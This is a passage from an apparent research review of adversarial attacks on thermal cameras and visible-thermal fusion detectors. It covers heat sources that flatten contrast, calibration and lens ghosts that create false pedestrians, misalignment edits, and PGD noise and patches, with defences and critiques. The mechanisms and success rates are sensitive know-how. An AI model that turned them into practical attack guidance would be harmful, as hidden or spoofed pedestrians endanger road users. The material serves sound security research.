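| Road | 3,500 | 3,100 | 85 | 3 | 106 | 102 |
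| Wall | 2,300 | 3,200 | 170 | 5 | 213 | 204 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 3,300 | 255 | 8 | 255 | 245 |
| Hot object | 50 | 13,000 | – | 255 | – | 255 |

With linear equalization, the hot object cuts the contrast between the pedestrian and the wall from 85 grey levels to 3. The pedestrian is as warm as before, but the detector receives an almost uniformly black image with one bright spot. With plateau equalization, the contrast falls from 42 levels to 41, because the hot object covers only 50 pixels and so gets a small share of the grey scale.

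### Does plateau equalization turn linear?

The attack depends on plateau equalization not always working as in the table, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They write that when no value in the histogram has enough pixels to reach the plateau limit, the software has nothing to cap and its output becomes linear. In three public thermal datasets, a limit of 2,500 produced this condition in 19% of images in the FLIR driving dataset, 35% in ASL and 61% in LTIR. With a limit of 3,500, the shares were 32%, 56% and 70%.

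This explanation does not fit the standard algorithm. *Plateau equalization algorithm for real-time display of high-quality infrared imagery* (Vickers, 1996) treats full histogram equalization as a special case of the method, which occurs when the cap has no effect. Full equalization still assigns levels by pixel count. In the invented image, the pedestrian would differ from the wall by only about 8 levels, but this difference would be about the same without the hot object.

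The effect itself is well supported. In the laboratory, adding a heat source reduced the pedestrian's brightness in one camera's images by up to 91%. The drop was the same wherever the pedestrian stood, as expected if the camera applied a linear mapping to the whole image. A linear formula with a scaling factor of 0.83 fitted the measurements.

A likely explanation is that commercial cameras do not run the textbook algorithm. FLIR's Boson camera, one of the three in the study, has a "linear percent" setting that FLIR says increases the spacing between objects of different temperatures. If such a setting adds a linear component, it could bring back the weakness that plateau equalization is supposed to remove.

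FLIR's *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* suggests raising the plateau value to keep the picture steady when a new object enters the scene. If Bhupathiraju and colleagues' explanation is right, a higher plateau value makes linear behaviour more likely, so this advice would increase the risk. Photographing a person beside a hot object at several plateau settings would show whether raising the value has this effect.

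### What flattening does to detection scores

To measure the effect on many scenes, the researchers recorded real heat sources with the Boson, pasted them into raw images from the FLIR dataset and applied linear equalization. They then ran three thermal-only detectors on the resulting images and measured each detector's mAP for pedestrians.

| Detector | No heat source | With heat source |
|---|---:|---:|
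| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | below 0.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.30 | below 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | below 0.1 |

The abstract gives the loss as 50%, which matches neither the proportional loss nor the loss in points. Every detector lost at least two thirds of its original score. In points, the losses were at least 0.20, 0.25 and 0.63, and no simple average of those minimums gives 0.50.

A larger problem is that the simulation appears to use linear equalization on every image, although the researchers found that only 19% to 32% of the FLIR images meet the condition for it at the two limits above. The scores therefore apply to scenes in which the camera is already vulnerable, and the average loss over ordinary driving would be smaller.

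The researchers also tried two other equalization methods. CLAHE adjusts contrast separately in different regions of the image, so a hot object mainly affects the region around it. BBHE splits the histogram at the average brightness, which a hot object shifts, and equalizes each half separately. The detectors missed 66% to 81% of targeted pedestrians with CLAHE and 72% to 87% with BBHE. For cars, the miss rates were 31% to 46% with CLAHE and 51% to 65% with BBHE. The paper doesn't give miss rates without the hot object alongside these figures, and detectors with a normal pedestrian score of 0.30 or 0.35 must miss many people anyway.

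FLIR's tutorial demonstrates CLAHE as a remedy for very hot objects. It may still help, but the 66% to 81% miss rates suggest it is not enough against a deliberate attack.

Some vehicles may avoid this weakness by not compressing the images in the camera. *Techniques For Scene-based Nonuniformity Correction In Shutterless Fir Cameras* (Kuybeda, Madar and Weissman, 2019), a patent application from the automotive camera company Adasky, describes a camera that sends an 8-bit stream to the driver's screen and a 14-bit stream to the computer that detects obstacles. That computer still has to scale the values for its network, but its designers can choose a method that limits the influence of one hot object.

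### A hot object stored as a correction

The second attack uses the camera's calibration. Each bolometer responds slightly differently to heat, and the differences change as the camera warms or cools. Without calibration, these differences would cover the image with a fixed pattern of noise.

One solution is a shutter that closes in front of the sensor every few minutes, so the camera can adjust its pixels until they all give the same reading for the shutter's uniform surface. This freezes the picture for a few hundred milliseconds. A car covers several metres in that time, which Kuybeda and colleagues consider too dangerous, so vehicle cameras often estimate the correction from the scene instead. Teledyne FLIR's *Boson Datasheet* (2025) lists such a "shutterless" method for the Boson.

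Shutterless calibration depends on movement. As a car drives, each pixel receives heat from sky, road, trees and buildings, so over time the averages for neighbouring pixels should be similar. If one pixel's average stays higher than its neighbours', the software treats the difference as drift and subtracts it. A hot object that stays in the same part of the image also raises the averages there, so the software subtracts its heat as if it were drift. After the object leaves the view, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the object until a later calibration replaces the correction.

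Bhupathiraju and colleagues model the correction as a weighted moving average:

$$I_t = \omega I_{new} + (1 - \omega) I_{t-1}$$

$I_t$ is the current value, $I_{t-1}$ is the previous one, $I_{new}$ is the latest measurement and $\omega$ is the weight of that measurement. The estimated weight for one camera is about 0.2. With that weight, the camera applies 20 units of a wrong 100-unit pixel correction after one step, 36 after two, 67 after five and 89 after ten.

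The artifact therefore grows after the heat source has gone. It took about 31 seconds to reach nearly full strength on one camera, 41 seconds on another and 2 minutes 48 seconds on the Boson. At 40 km/h, a car would travel about 340 metres in the shortest of these times and almost 1.9 kilometres in the longest, so anyone investigating a sudden stop would find nothing unusual where it happened.

If the hot object has a human outline, the leftover patch has one too. The researchers added such dark figures to 3,749 FLIR test images. YOLOv8 detected false pedestrians in up to 91.3% of the images, YOLOv5 in up to 93.9% and Faster R-CNN in up to 100%. The researchers used simple silhouettes and did not optimize them against the detectors.

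Harris and Chiang (1998), in *Minimizing The "ghosting" Artifact In Scene-based Nonuniformity Correction*, already described how an object that moves too little can "burn in" and stay visible for thousands of images after it has left. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the deliberate use of this fault and tested its effect on a pedestrian detector. The University of Florida, which led their work, calls all three vulnerabilities previously unknown, which is too strong for this one, at least as a fault.

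### Ghosts from the lens

The third attack uses reflections inside the lens. In an ordinary camera, light from a bright lamp can bounce between the glass surfaces and form a second, fainter spot called a ghost. The ghost usually takes the polygonal shape of the camera's aperture, the opening that lets in light. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, thermal cameras have circular apertures and lens materials that scatter little heat, so the ghost keeps the shape of the source. A human-shaped source produces a human-shaped ghost on the opposite side of the image centre.

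Unlike a calibration artifact, a ghost is brighter than the background, like a warm person at night, and appears only while the source is in view. Ghosts caused each of the three thermal-only detectors to falsely detect pedestrians in at least 99.7% of the FLIR images. The figure's pose made little difference for ghosts, whereas calibration artifacts worked best when the arms and legs were clearly separated.

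Real ghosts could trigger a detection only on the Boson. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report in their conference slides that the ghosts were too faint on the other two cameras.

The equalization attack weakens the ghost attack, because a hot object that flattens the image's contrast also dims its own ghost. The researchers therefore set the Boson's plateau limit below the histogram's peaks when they measured ghosts and above them when they tested hiding pedestrians. The two attacks would probably not both work as well against a Boson with one fixed setting as they did in the study.

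### Driving tests with the thermal camera alone

For the outdoor tests, the researchers mounted the Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130 on a small ground robot and on a car. The slides associate these cameras with automotive, robotics and drone use respectively. The researchers ran the three thermal-only detectors on the recorded images, without using visible-camera images. The paper reports no test of automatic braking.

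The table shows the results of tests with the car driving at 40 km/h. In the first test, a real pedestrian stood beside the heat source. In the second, which needed no pedestrian, the car drove 500 metres after the calibration attack.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed (%) | False pedestrian reported (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boson | 100 | at least 55.1 |
| T2S | 93–100 | at least 91.8 |
| XK-C130 | 43–78 | at least 83.6 |

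The ranges and minimums cover the three detectors. The Boson did worst in the first test and best in the second, so a buyer cannot rank these cameras by a single security score. The Boson's calibration artifacts were smaller in the image, so detectors were less likely to mistake them for a person. The XK-C130 did best in the first test, perhaps because it uses a proprietary equalization method.

The results were similar when the robot moved at 5 or 10 km/h. The two YOLO detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from the T2S and the Boson, and Faster R-CNN missed the pedestrian in 90% to 97% of them. For the XK-C130, the paper gives miss rates of 56% and 48%. Calibration produced false pedestrians in at least 94.6% of T2S images, 81% of XK-C130 images and 61% of Boson images.

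Daylight made little difference to the equalization attack, but it made calibration artifacts harder to produce because the surfaces behind them were warmer. On the Boson, the false pedestrian appeared in 90% of images at night and 73% by day, even though the daytime attack lasted longer.

The researchers did not test ghosts at road speed, because their small heat source had to be close to the camera and a fast approach would have risked a crash. With the robot moving at 2.5 km/h, Faster R-CNN reported a false pedestrian in 76% of images, YOLOv5 in 28% and YOLOv8 in 24%. In still images, the rates had been between 61% and 100%. Even slow movement weakened the attack considerably, so the high rates from still images are weak evidence of how well it would work in moving traffic.

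The miss rates for real pedestrians are more convincing because the study includes a comparison without heat. In night-time tests with a stationary camera, all three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time when the heat source was absent. But the Boson's 100% miss rate might be lower with other settings. For the stationary tests, the researchers deliberately set its plateau limit high to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, and they don't describe a different setting for the drives.

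The paper also doesn't report how many times the car drove each route, so the 100% success rate could be based on many drives or only one.

A calibration artifact stays at the same place and size in the picture, whereas a real pedestrian ahead appears larger as the car approaches. At 40 km/h, a person 40 metres ahead doubles in apparent size in under two seconds. Single-image tests cannot reveal this difference, but software that follows objects from frame to frame could use it to reject the false figure. The software might still brake before it had enough frames to be sure.

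### Fused detectors with one corrupted image

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested fused detectors only on altered dataset images. They added the recorded effects to the thermal half of each FLIR image pair and left the visible half unchanged. The two detectors were DAMSDet, which uses mid fusion, and an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN. Before the attack, both scored at least 0.94 mAP for pedestrians and 0.98 for cars.

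| Effect | DAMSDet (mid fusion) | Faster R-CNN (early fusion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in pedestrian mAP from equalization | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Fall in car mAP from equalization | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| False pedestrians from calibration artifacts, highest rate | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| False pedestrians from ghosts, highest rate | 98.0% | 91.1% |

The early-fusion detector did little better than a thermal camera alone. Faster R-CNN lost at least 86% of its pedestrian score when it had only the thermal image, and 80% to 85% when it also had an intact visible image. The comparison is rough because the two versions started from such different scores (0.73 and at least 0.94) that they were probably tested on different images. Still, every pair included an intact image of the pedestrian, and the early-fusion network made little use of it. DAMSDet, by contrast, kept about two thirds of its score.

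The visible image gave more protection against calibration artifacts, which fooled Faster R-CNN every time in the thermal-only tests but at most 69.7% of the time after fusion. For both kinds of artifact, the fusion tests used the pose that had worked best against thermal-only detectors, so their results are close to the worst case for a simple silhouette.

The abstract reports a 45% loss for fusion models, but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. The figure most likely comes from the early-fusion detector, whose pedestrian score fell by 0.80 and car score by 0.10, an average of 0.45. That would be a normal way to calculate mAP, but it combines a near-total failure on pedestrians with a small loss on cars. The separate figures of 0.80 and 0.31 are more useful for assessing the risk to pedestrians.

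Those figures don't fully match the instructions that accompany the study's software. The instructions give mAP scores after the attack of 0.24 for the early-fusion detector and 0.55 for DAMSDet, but subtracting the reported losses from a starting score between 0.94 and 1 gives 0.14 to 0.20 and 0.63 to 0.69. The instructions also give DAMSDet's calibration result as 56% in one place and 43.6% in another. If the 56% was rounded from 56.4%, the two add up to 100%, so someone may have counted failures instead of successes.

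### Why one camera is enough

In night-time training images, pedestrians appear mainly in the thermal image. A ghost does too, so a fused detector gives little weight to its absence from the visible image.

DAMSDet takes this further by choosing the most prominent features of each object. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that the ghost's brightness overwhelms this selection. Consistent with their explanation, DAMSDet accepted the bright ghosts in up to 98.0% of images but the dark calibration artifacts in at most 56.4%.

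An attacker can hide a pedestrian by making them look less warm, because a detector that relies more on the thermal image than the visible one is then less likely to detect them. Detection of cars fell less, probably because cars are large and easy to recognize in the visible image.

A reliability score for the whole thermal image, like TriNetra's, could help against a hot object that turns nearly the whole picture black, because the score should drop sharply. The score would help little against a ghost, which leaves the rest of the image sharp and well exposed.

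In daylight, separate detectors would help against both attacks, because a visible-only detector could still find the hidden pedestrian and would report nobody where the ghost appears. At night, that detector might report nobody in both cases.

### Three repairs inside the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a change to the signal processing for each attack. The first is to equalization. Because a hot object produces a sharp spike in the histogram, the software finds such spikes and ignores them when it assigns grey levels. In the invented image, it would ignore the value of 13,000, and the pedestrian would regain almost all of the lost contrast.

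The researchers tested the repair on photographs of a pedestrian standing beside a heat source, with 100 frames at each of four distances, so the frames cover only four different situations. With the repair, Faster R-CNN found the person in 96.3% to 100% of frames. The slides give the rate without it as 0%. The paper's introduction also says that the repair cuts the mAP loss from 50% to 4%, but the defence section doesn't include that comparison, and the origin of the 50% figure is unclear, as it is in the abstract.

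To check for side effects, the team applied the repair to 565 FLIR images with ordinary heat sources such as sunlight. The repaired images looked much the same as normally processed ones, with an average structural similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. This score does not measure whether a detector finds as many people in the repaired images, which would have been easy to test on the same set.

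FLIR's Boson already has a similar setting, called "outlier cut", which FLIR says can ignore unusually hot or cold objects so that they do not dominate the histogram. The paper does not mention testing it. This would be the most useful comparison to add, because a carmaker could adopt an existing setting much more easily than a new algorithm.

*Task Driven Neural Adaptive Gain Control* (Javidnia, 2025) describes a small network that converts 16-bit images to 8 bits. The network first learns to imitate camera makers' methods, then adjusts the conversion to improve detection. It adds less than 5 milliseconds per image. The method is designed for accuracy on ordinary scenes, so its resistance to a deliberately placed heat source would need a separate test.

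The second repair changes calibration so that the software counts how many frames in a row each pixel's correction has increased. If the count passes a limit, the software stops updating that pixel until the correction starts to fall. This suppressed the artifact on images from the Boson. The researchers also had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes with the heat source present. Small body movements kept interrupting the count, so the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, and Faster R-CNN still detected the person with a confidence of 92%.

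Earlier engineers had similar ideas. In *Scene-Based Nonuniformity Correction with Reduced Ghosting Using a Gated LMS Algorithm*, Hardie, Baxley and colleagues (2009) stopped updating a pixel's correction when the scene it viewed did not change. This greatly reduced burn-in but slightly slowed calibration. For a related method, they also proposed ignoring extreme values, which can distort the correction even when brief. The method in Adasky's patent application gives little weight to saturated pixels and to regions that hardly change.

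The new repair probably also causes the slower settling that Hardie and colleagues found. Real drift can also increase steadily, for example while a camera warms up after a cold start, so a rule that pauses after a long increase could leave genuine noise in the picture. The five-minute test with a pedestrian does not cover this.

In the third repair, when the software finds a spot hot enough to cause a ghost, it darkens the corresponding place on the other side of the image centre, where the ghost would appear. This removed the ghosts in all of the researchers' tests. They point out that people are not hot enough to trigger the darkening.

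But a real person could be standing in the area that the software darkens, and the paper does not report a test of this case. If the repair dims the person along with the ghost, an attacker could use it to hide a pedestrian. A safer version might mark the area as unreliable and rely on another sensor there.

Fixing only one fault is risky, according to the slides, because better equalization restores contrast across the whole scene and so makes ghosts clearer too. The three repairs were designed to work together, but the paper reports results for each one separately and only with thermal images, so it doesn't show how much they would help a fused detector.

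The paper also reports no adaptive attack. Each repair detects a particular sign of the original attack, such as a sharp spike, an uninterrupted increase or a very hot spot, and an adaptive attacker would try to avoid producing that sign. Until someone tests such an attack, the 100% suppression rates for calibration artifacts and ghosts apply only to the attacks in the study.

Other sensors could provide a check that does not depend on the thermal camera. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would find no solid object where the ghost appears. However, Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that lidar works less well in fog and rain, and that radar gives too little detail to identify what it detects. A lens hood would reduce ghosts but narrow the view. That may be acceptable for a fixed security camera, but it is a poor choice for a car.

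### The limits of the study and the makers' response

The researchers describe their outdoor tests as controlled and mostly limited to nearby heat sources, because the source they used was small. They expect that a larger hot surface, such as an engine or exhaust part, could have the same effect from farther away. Exhaust pipes and direct sunlight could also cause calibration artifacts without an attacker, so the fault is a safety problem too. The study did not measure how often this happens in normal traffic or how large a source would need to be at longer range.

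Other researchers can check much of the data analysis. NDSS had reviewers examine the software and data behind its papers, and secartifacts, a website that publishes such reviews, lists the study as one of 70 submissions, out of 114, that earned a "Reproduced" badge. The study's instructions for reviewers cover the detectors, the altered images and some of the outdoor recordings. A reviewer following them would confirm that the software produces the main results from those images, but would not repeat the drives.

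The researchers informed the makers of the three cameras and were still waiting for a response when they wrote the paper. In the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (March 2026), Sara Rampazzi, who leads the group, hopes that the makers will change their algorithms but does not expect to hear from them, since they are often secretive about their technology. The makers' cooperation matters because the repairs require access to the camera's internal processing. A carmaker that receives only finished 8-bit images cannot recover the contrast that equalization has removed.

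## Altering or shifting the images before they are combined

Once a thermal camera has sent an image, anyone who can write to the link or the computer receiving it can change the pixels directly. They need no heat source or patterned clothing, and they can make changes that no object in the scene could cause. Researchers have tried two kinds of change on fused systems, shifting one object's heat signature so that it no longer lines up with the visible object and adding faint noise across the images.

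### Who could change the images

Most papers on these attacks assume the attacker has access to the images and don't explain how the attacker would get it. Researchers usually run these attacks themselves to find out how badly a network can fail.

An intruder in a vehicle's internal network is a more realistic case. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) assumed such an intruder in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DejaVu, tampers with timing so that the software combines camera and lidar data from different moments. They tested it on an automotive Ethernet testbed and in a driving simulation, and reported collisions and phantom braking. DejaVu targets a camera paired with lidar, but a visible-thermal pair also needs images from the same moment.

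At a guarded site, an intruder could attack the recorder or the cable between the camera and the computer. Editing stored video would change the evidence but not the live alarm, unless the detector reads its images from the recorder. Software flaws in the cameras could also give an attacker access.

An attacker with this much control rarely needs a subtle attack, because they could freeze the picture or replay an empty scene. Subtle changes mainly help when an operator or a program checks the video for obvious tampering. They are also useful for testing, since a network that fails after a small digital change may fail after a physical one too.

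### Why one object can stay misaligned

Registration software usually treats misalignment as a property of the two cameras. It finds the matching position $x'$ for each point $x$ with one formula for the whole image:

$$x' = Ax + t$$

The matrix $A$ rotates and stretches the image, and $t$ shifts it, with six numbers between them. *Bridging Severe Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2026) builds this kind of correction into the detector and trains it on drone images with artificial rotation, stretching and shifts.

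A correction that uses the same six numbers for the whole image cannot realign a single displaced object. Suppose a car covers 1% of the image and appears 10 pixels too far left in the thermal image, while the road and buildings still line up. Shifting the whole thermal image 10 pixels to the right would correct the car but misalign the other 99%, so the best overall fit leaves the car where it is.

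Single objects also become misaligned in ordinary use. Side-by-side cameras line up exactly at only one distance, and they may take their pictures at different moments. The thermal camera in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* could not take pictures on command, so the researchers let both cameras run freely and stored a timestamp with each image. *AnyThermal* (2026) describes a better setup, in which an electrical pulse makes the thermal cameras record in step with the visible ones, 30 times a second.

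If the two pictures are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, an object of width $w$ that crosses the view at speed $v$ shifts by this fraction of its own width:

$$q = \frac{v\,\Delta t}{w}$$

The distance and the lens don't affect the size of the shift relative to the object, because they scale both equally. If the two images are one frame apart at 30 frames a second, a pedestrian half a metre wide who walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second shifts by 10% of their width. A car 4.5 metres long that crosses at 54 km/h shifts by 11% of its length.

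Two equal boxes offset sideways by a fraction $q$ of their width have an intersection over union of $(1-q)/(1+q)$. For the pedestrian, this is 0.82 after one frame, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. It falls below 0.5 when the shift exceeds a third of the person's width, which takes a gap of more than about 3.4 frames (0.11 seconds).

Public datasets contain many such shifts. *Cross-modal Offset-guided Dynamic Alignment and Fusion for Weakly Aligned UAV Object Detection* (2025) reports noticeable misalignment in about 35% of the bounding boxes in DroneVehicle, usually by no more than 15 pixels. A given shift affects small targets most. In about one in six image pairs in *AVID* (2026), a dataset of tiny aerial targets, the shift was larger than the pair's median target.

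### Moving an object's heat

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents CamoShift, an attack based on object-level misalignment. It begins with a patch that imitates a natural surface such as rust or dried mud. As in CDUPatch, a small network predicts how the printed colours would appear in a thermal image.

The new part is an edit to the thermal image, in which software cuts out the object, fills the hole with generated background, and pastes the object back slightly to one side with softened edges. A second network sets the direction and size of the shift for each object.

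The maximum shift depends on the cell size of the detector's feature grid, which is 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The shift stays below one and a half cells in each direction (12, 24 or 48 pixels), which is enough to move a car's heat into a neighbouring cell. A network that merges features cell by cell then combines the car in the visible image with cold road in the infrared image, and the car's heat with road in the visible image.

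Zhu, Ming and colleagues define a strict attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if the detector reports nothing at either the vehicle's visible position or its shifted infrared position. On DroneVehicle, the ordinary success rate against YOLOv8 was 93.7% and the strict rate was 78.4%. The difference is the 15.3% of cases in which the detector missed the vehicle at its visible position but found it at its infrared one. Those detections would still have set off an alarm, so the strict rate is the better guide to risk.

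The table gives strict success rates in percent. The researchers optimized CamoShift against COMO, a fused detector, so the other two CamoShift columns measure transfer.

| Dataset | CamoShift on YOLOv8 | CamoShift on C2Former | CamoShift on COMO | CDUPatch on COMO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DroneVehicle | 78.44 | 86.96 | 64.23 | 54.54 |
| M3FD | 76.71 | 67.08 | 65.84 | 44.40 |
| LLVIP | 64.28 | 73.64 | 57.32 | 24.29 |
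| VEDAI (aerial images of vehicles) | 67.72 | 71.72 | 62.50 | 49.76 |

Patches with random content had success rates of only 2% to 18%, so most of the effect comes from the attack. COMO resisted the attack best on every dataset, even though the attack was designed for it. Estimating offsets between the two images during fusion may have helped, but C2Former also aligns features, and it did worse than YOLOv8 on three of the four datasets.

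The comparison with CDUPatch is uneven because CDUPatch changes only the area of the patch, while CamoShift can cut out and move the object's entire thermal image. Even so, CamoShift's lead was not always large. Against COMO on DroneVehicle, an adapted version of the hot and cold blocks achieved 62.70%, less than two percentage points behind CamoShift.

On the same test, CamoShift lowered mAP from 88.14 to 21.81, while the blocks lowered it only to 54.01. Scoring could explain part of this gap. If the correct boxes stay at the visible position, a detection around the shifted heat can count as both a missed object and a false detection. The paper doesn't say which position the scoring used.

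### How much of the effect comes from the shift?

Zhu, Ming and colleagues added the parts of CamoShift one at a time and measured the strict success rate against COMO on DroneVehicle. The rate was 32.3% without any of the new parts and rose to 53.1% with a thermal version of the patch. Adding camouflage lowered it to 44.2%, adding the shift raised it to 60.2%, and better balancing attack strength and camouflage raised it to 64.2%.

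They conclude that breaking the alignment is the main contribution. The shift added 16 points, but the thermal patch had added almost 21, so this test doesn't support the claim. They also report no result for the shift without a patch.

A more important missing comparison is a test that only erases the object from the thermal image. This would have been easy, since the software already erases the object before pasting it back. Missing heat alone was enough to hide the firefighters in ROTX-MP from some fused detectors. Without the comparison, it is unclear whether misplaced heat does more harm than missing heat. If it doesn't, an attacker has no reason to shift the heat instead of removing it.

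The evidence that the patch is inconspicuous is also limited. The researchers measured structural similarity between the patched area and the original surface. Rust scored 0.9738 and a floral pattern scored almost the same, 0.9734. A guard would probably find flowers on a lorry much stranger than rust, so this score is a poor substitute for asking people whether the patch looks out of place.

### Real misalignment does less damage

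The shift in CamoShift is meant to represent what happens in moving scenes when the cameras differ in exposure time, frame rate or sensor readout. However, the paper creates the shift entirely by digital editing and reports no physical trial.

*Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) tested real shifts from unsynchronized drone cameras. On a subset of images with large shifts, C2Former's score fell from 73.1 to 62.0, and the score of a detector designed for this problem fell from 76.5 to 70.6. CamoShift reduced C2Former's mAP on DroneVehicle from 91.03 to 19.40, a loss of 72 points compared with 11 for the real shifts. The tests differ, and CamoShift also adds a patch and chooses the most harmful shift, so the real images better show the effect of poor synchronization alone.

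The specialized detector's smaller loss also weakens the premise of Zhu, Ming and colleagues that current systems treat misalignment strictly as an error of the whole image. Some detectors are designed to handle shifts of single objects, and CamoShift should have been tested on one of them.

*HyperUAV* (2026) tested whole-image shifts under more controlled conditions. It used 1,525 DroneVehicle pairs with identical bounding boxes in both images and moved the visible image in steps. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, but more slowly for the paper's detector than for the baseline. Both detectors had been trained on the original pairs.

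None of these studies measures how many people a detector misses when there is a known time gap between the visible and thermal cameras. Such a test would be simple to run and would show what an intruder could achieve by delaying one video stream. A delay is much easier to cause than CamoShift's edits, but it gives the attacker less control because the shift depends on each object's movement. A person who stands still in front of a fixed camera doesn't shift at all.

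### Training on attacked images

The second kind of digital attack changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, changes each one slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. After each step, it trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 4/255, no brightness value changes by more than 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see.

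Adversarial training uses these attacks as lessons. For a network $f$ with adjustable settings $\theta$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a visible-thermal pair, $\delta$ is the change to both images, $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the error. The inner part searches for the most harmful change within the limit. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed images. In practice, training alternates between the two.

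Much of this research concerns image fusion, a form of early fusion in which one network merges the visible and infrared images into a single picture and another interprets it. The second network often performs semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "person" or "car" to every pixel. Researchers score the segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes.

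Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe *PAIF* as the first systematic attempt to make image fusion protect the second network from attack. They first train the fusion network with noise of several strengths, then train both networks together on clean and attacked images.

In *A2RNet*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) focused on keeping the fused image itself stable. Because no correct fused image exists, they used the output of an ordinary fusion network as the reference for both the attack and the training.

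*AD-SRF* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack to find weaknesses, with the aim of improving the segmentation of ordinary images. One network learns to add harmful noise to the fused image, while a second, the "defender", learns to add a faint correction.

The table gives the scores in percent.

| System | Task and dataset | Attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
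| PAIF, ordinary training | Segmentation, MFNet | PGD, 4/255 | 56.5 | 17.9 |
| PAIF, full training method | Segmentation, MFNet | PGD, 4/255 | 51.8 | 36.1 |
| A2RNet | Detection, M3FD | PGD, 4/255 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| AD-SRF without the defender | Segmentation, MFNet | Learned noise | 59.61 | 57.77 |
| AD-SRF with the defender | Segmentation, MFNet | Learned noise | 61.65 | 61.01 |

PAIF provides the clearest evidence because it reports the same network with and without the special training, and because its attack directly targets the segmentation. The training doubled the score under attack but lowered the score on clean images by 4.7 points. This drop varied greatly by class, with the clean score for people falling only from 72.4 to 71.2 and the score for road bumps falling from 57.2 to 31.2. At twice the noise limit, the overall score was 31.4 with the training and 15.7 without it.

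*PAIF* obscures this trade-off in its main comparison, which lists a clean score of 56.5 beside an attacked score of 36.1. No single network achieved both; the clean score comes from the ordinarily trained network and the attacked score from the specially trained one.

Liu and colleagues also tested three segmentation networks that merge features, as in mid fusion. After standard adversarial training, these scored 11.8 to 18.6 under the 4/255 attack, compared with 32.8 for PAIF's network after the same kind of training. This suggests that image fusion is easier to protect, although the designs differ in other ways. The protection was also modest for object detection. On M3FD, PAIF's mAP fell from 0.483 on clean images to 0.283 under an attack limit of 1/255.

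A2RNet's loss of 2.4 points is much smaller than PAIF's, but the two attacks have different targets. The attack on A2RNet is designed to degrade the fused image and affects the detector only indirectly. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian would instead try to increase the detector's error, just as the attack in *PAIF* tries to increase the segmentation error. The attack on A2RNet did use more steps, 20 compared with 5 for PAIF.

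Li, Yu and colleagues don't report how the same network scores on unattacked images after ordinary training, so it is unclear how much A2RNet's protection lowers that score. *AD-SRF* gives a rough indication. On FMB, another street dataset, segmentation of unattacked A2RNet images scored 59.89, while most other image-fusion methods scored between 61 and 62. The MFNet comparison doesn't help, because A2RNet's results are identical to those of another method, Text-IF, in every class.

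AD-SRF's results provide little evidence about security. Its learned noise lowered the undefended score by less than 2 points, while PGD lowered the score of PAIF's ordinarily trained network by 38.6 points. The defender was also tested against the same attacker it had trained with, and the noise was added after fusion. Someone who altered the camera images would also affect the defender, because it computes its correction from those images. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues have good evidence for their own goal, since the defender raised the clean score by about 2 points.

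### Patches found by trial and error

*Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses AP-PCO, a black-box method that, unlike PGD, doesn't need access to a network's internals. AP-PCO pastes a coloured disc into both images, then varies the disc's position and colours for up to 200 rounds per image, keeping the variants that most disrupt the network's predictions.

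The researchers tested the attack on tasks that produce a result for every part of the image, including segmentation and crowd counting. They used 100 randomly chosen test images from each dataset. The table gives the average error in people for counting and mIoU in percent for segmentation. A stronger attack raises the counting error and lowers the mIoU.

| Network | Task | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
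|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BL+IADM | Counting | 13.70 | 14.20 | 40.55 |
| CAGNet | Counting | 11.15 | 11.41 | 21.05 |
| CFAFNet | Counting | 11.15 | 11.11 | 59.19 |
| Openress | Segmentation | 24.41 | 6.99 | 6.69 |
| FEANet | Segmentation | 52.52 | 50.32 | 1.58 |
| SGFNet | Segmentation | 53.40 | 52.58 | 39.62 |

The random-patch control shows that optimization caused nearly all of the damage on five of the six networks. On the sixth, Openress, almost any disc ruined the output. FEANet failed almost completely even though the disc covers less than 2% of a 640-by-480 image.

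Attacks often worked when only one of the two images was changed. With BL+IADM, a patch in the thermal image alone raised the counting error to 36.92, an increase 86% as large as the one from patching both images. A patch in the visible image alone raised the error to 21.36.

The researchers also attacked three image-fusion networks, and the quality scores of the fused images hardly changed. A fusion network may copy the disc into its output, which leaves the rest of the image intact but could still cause errors in a network that interprets the image.

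AP-PCO is less practical than the term "black-box" suggests. When it attacks segmentation, it ranks patches by mIoU, which requires the correct label for every pixel. It also designs a new patch for each image. It creates the thermal version of the patch by converting the colours to grey and reducing their contrast, without modelling the heat a real disc would emit. Li, He and colleagues photographed patches in a laboratory corridor but report no success rate.

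The paper's conclusion that three common defences failed is a little harsh. JPEG compression and a smoothing filter each removed almost two fifths of the counting error the attack added. The third defence detected 22% of attacked images, but it compares the network's output with the true crowd map, which a working system wouldn't have.

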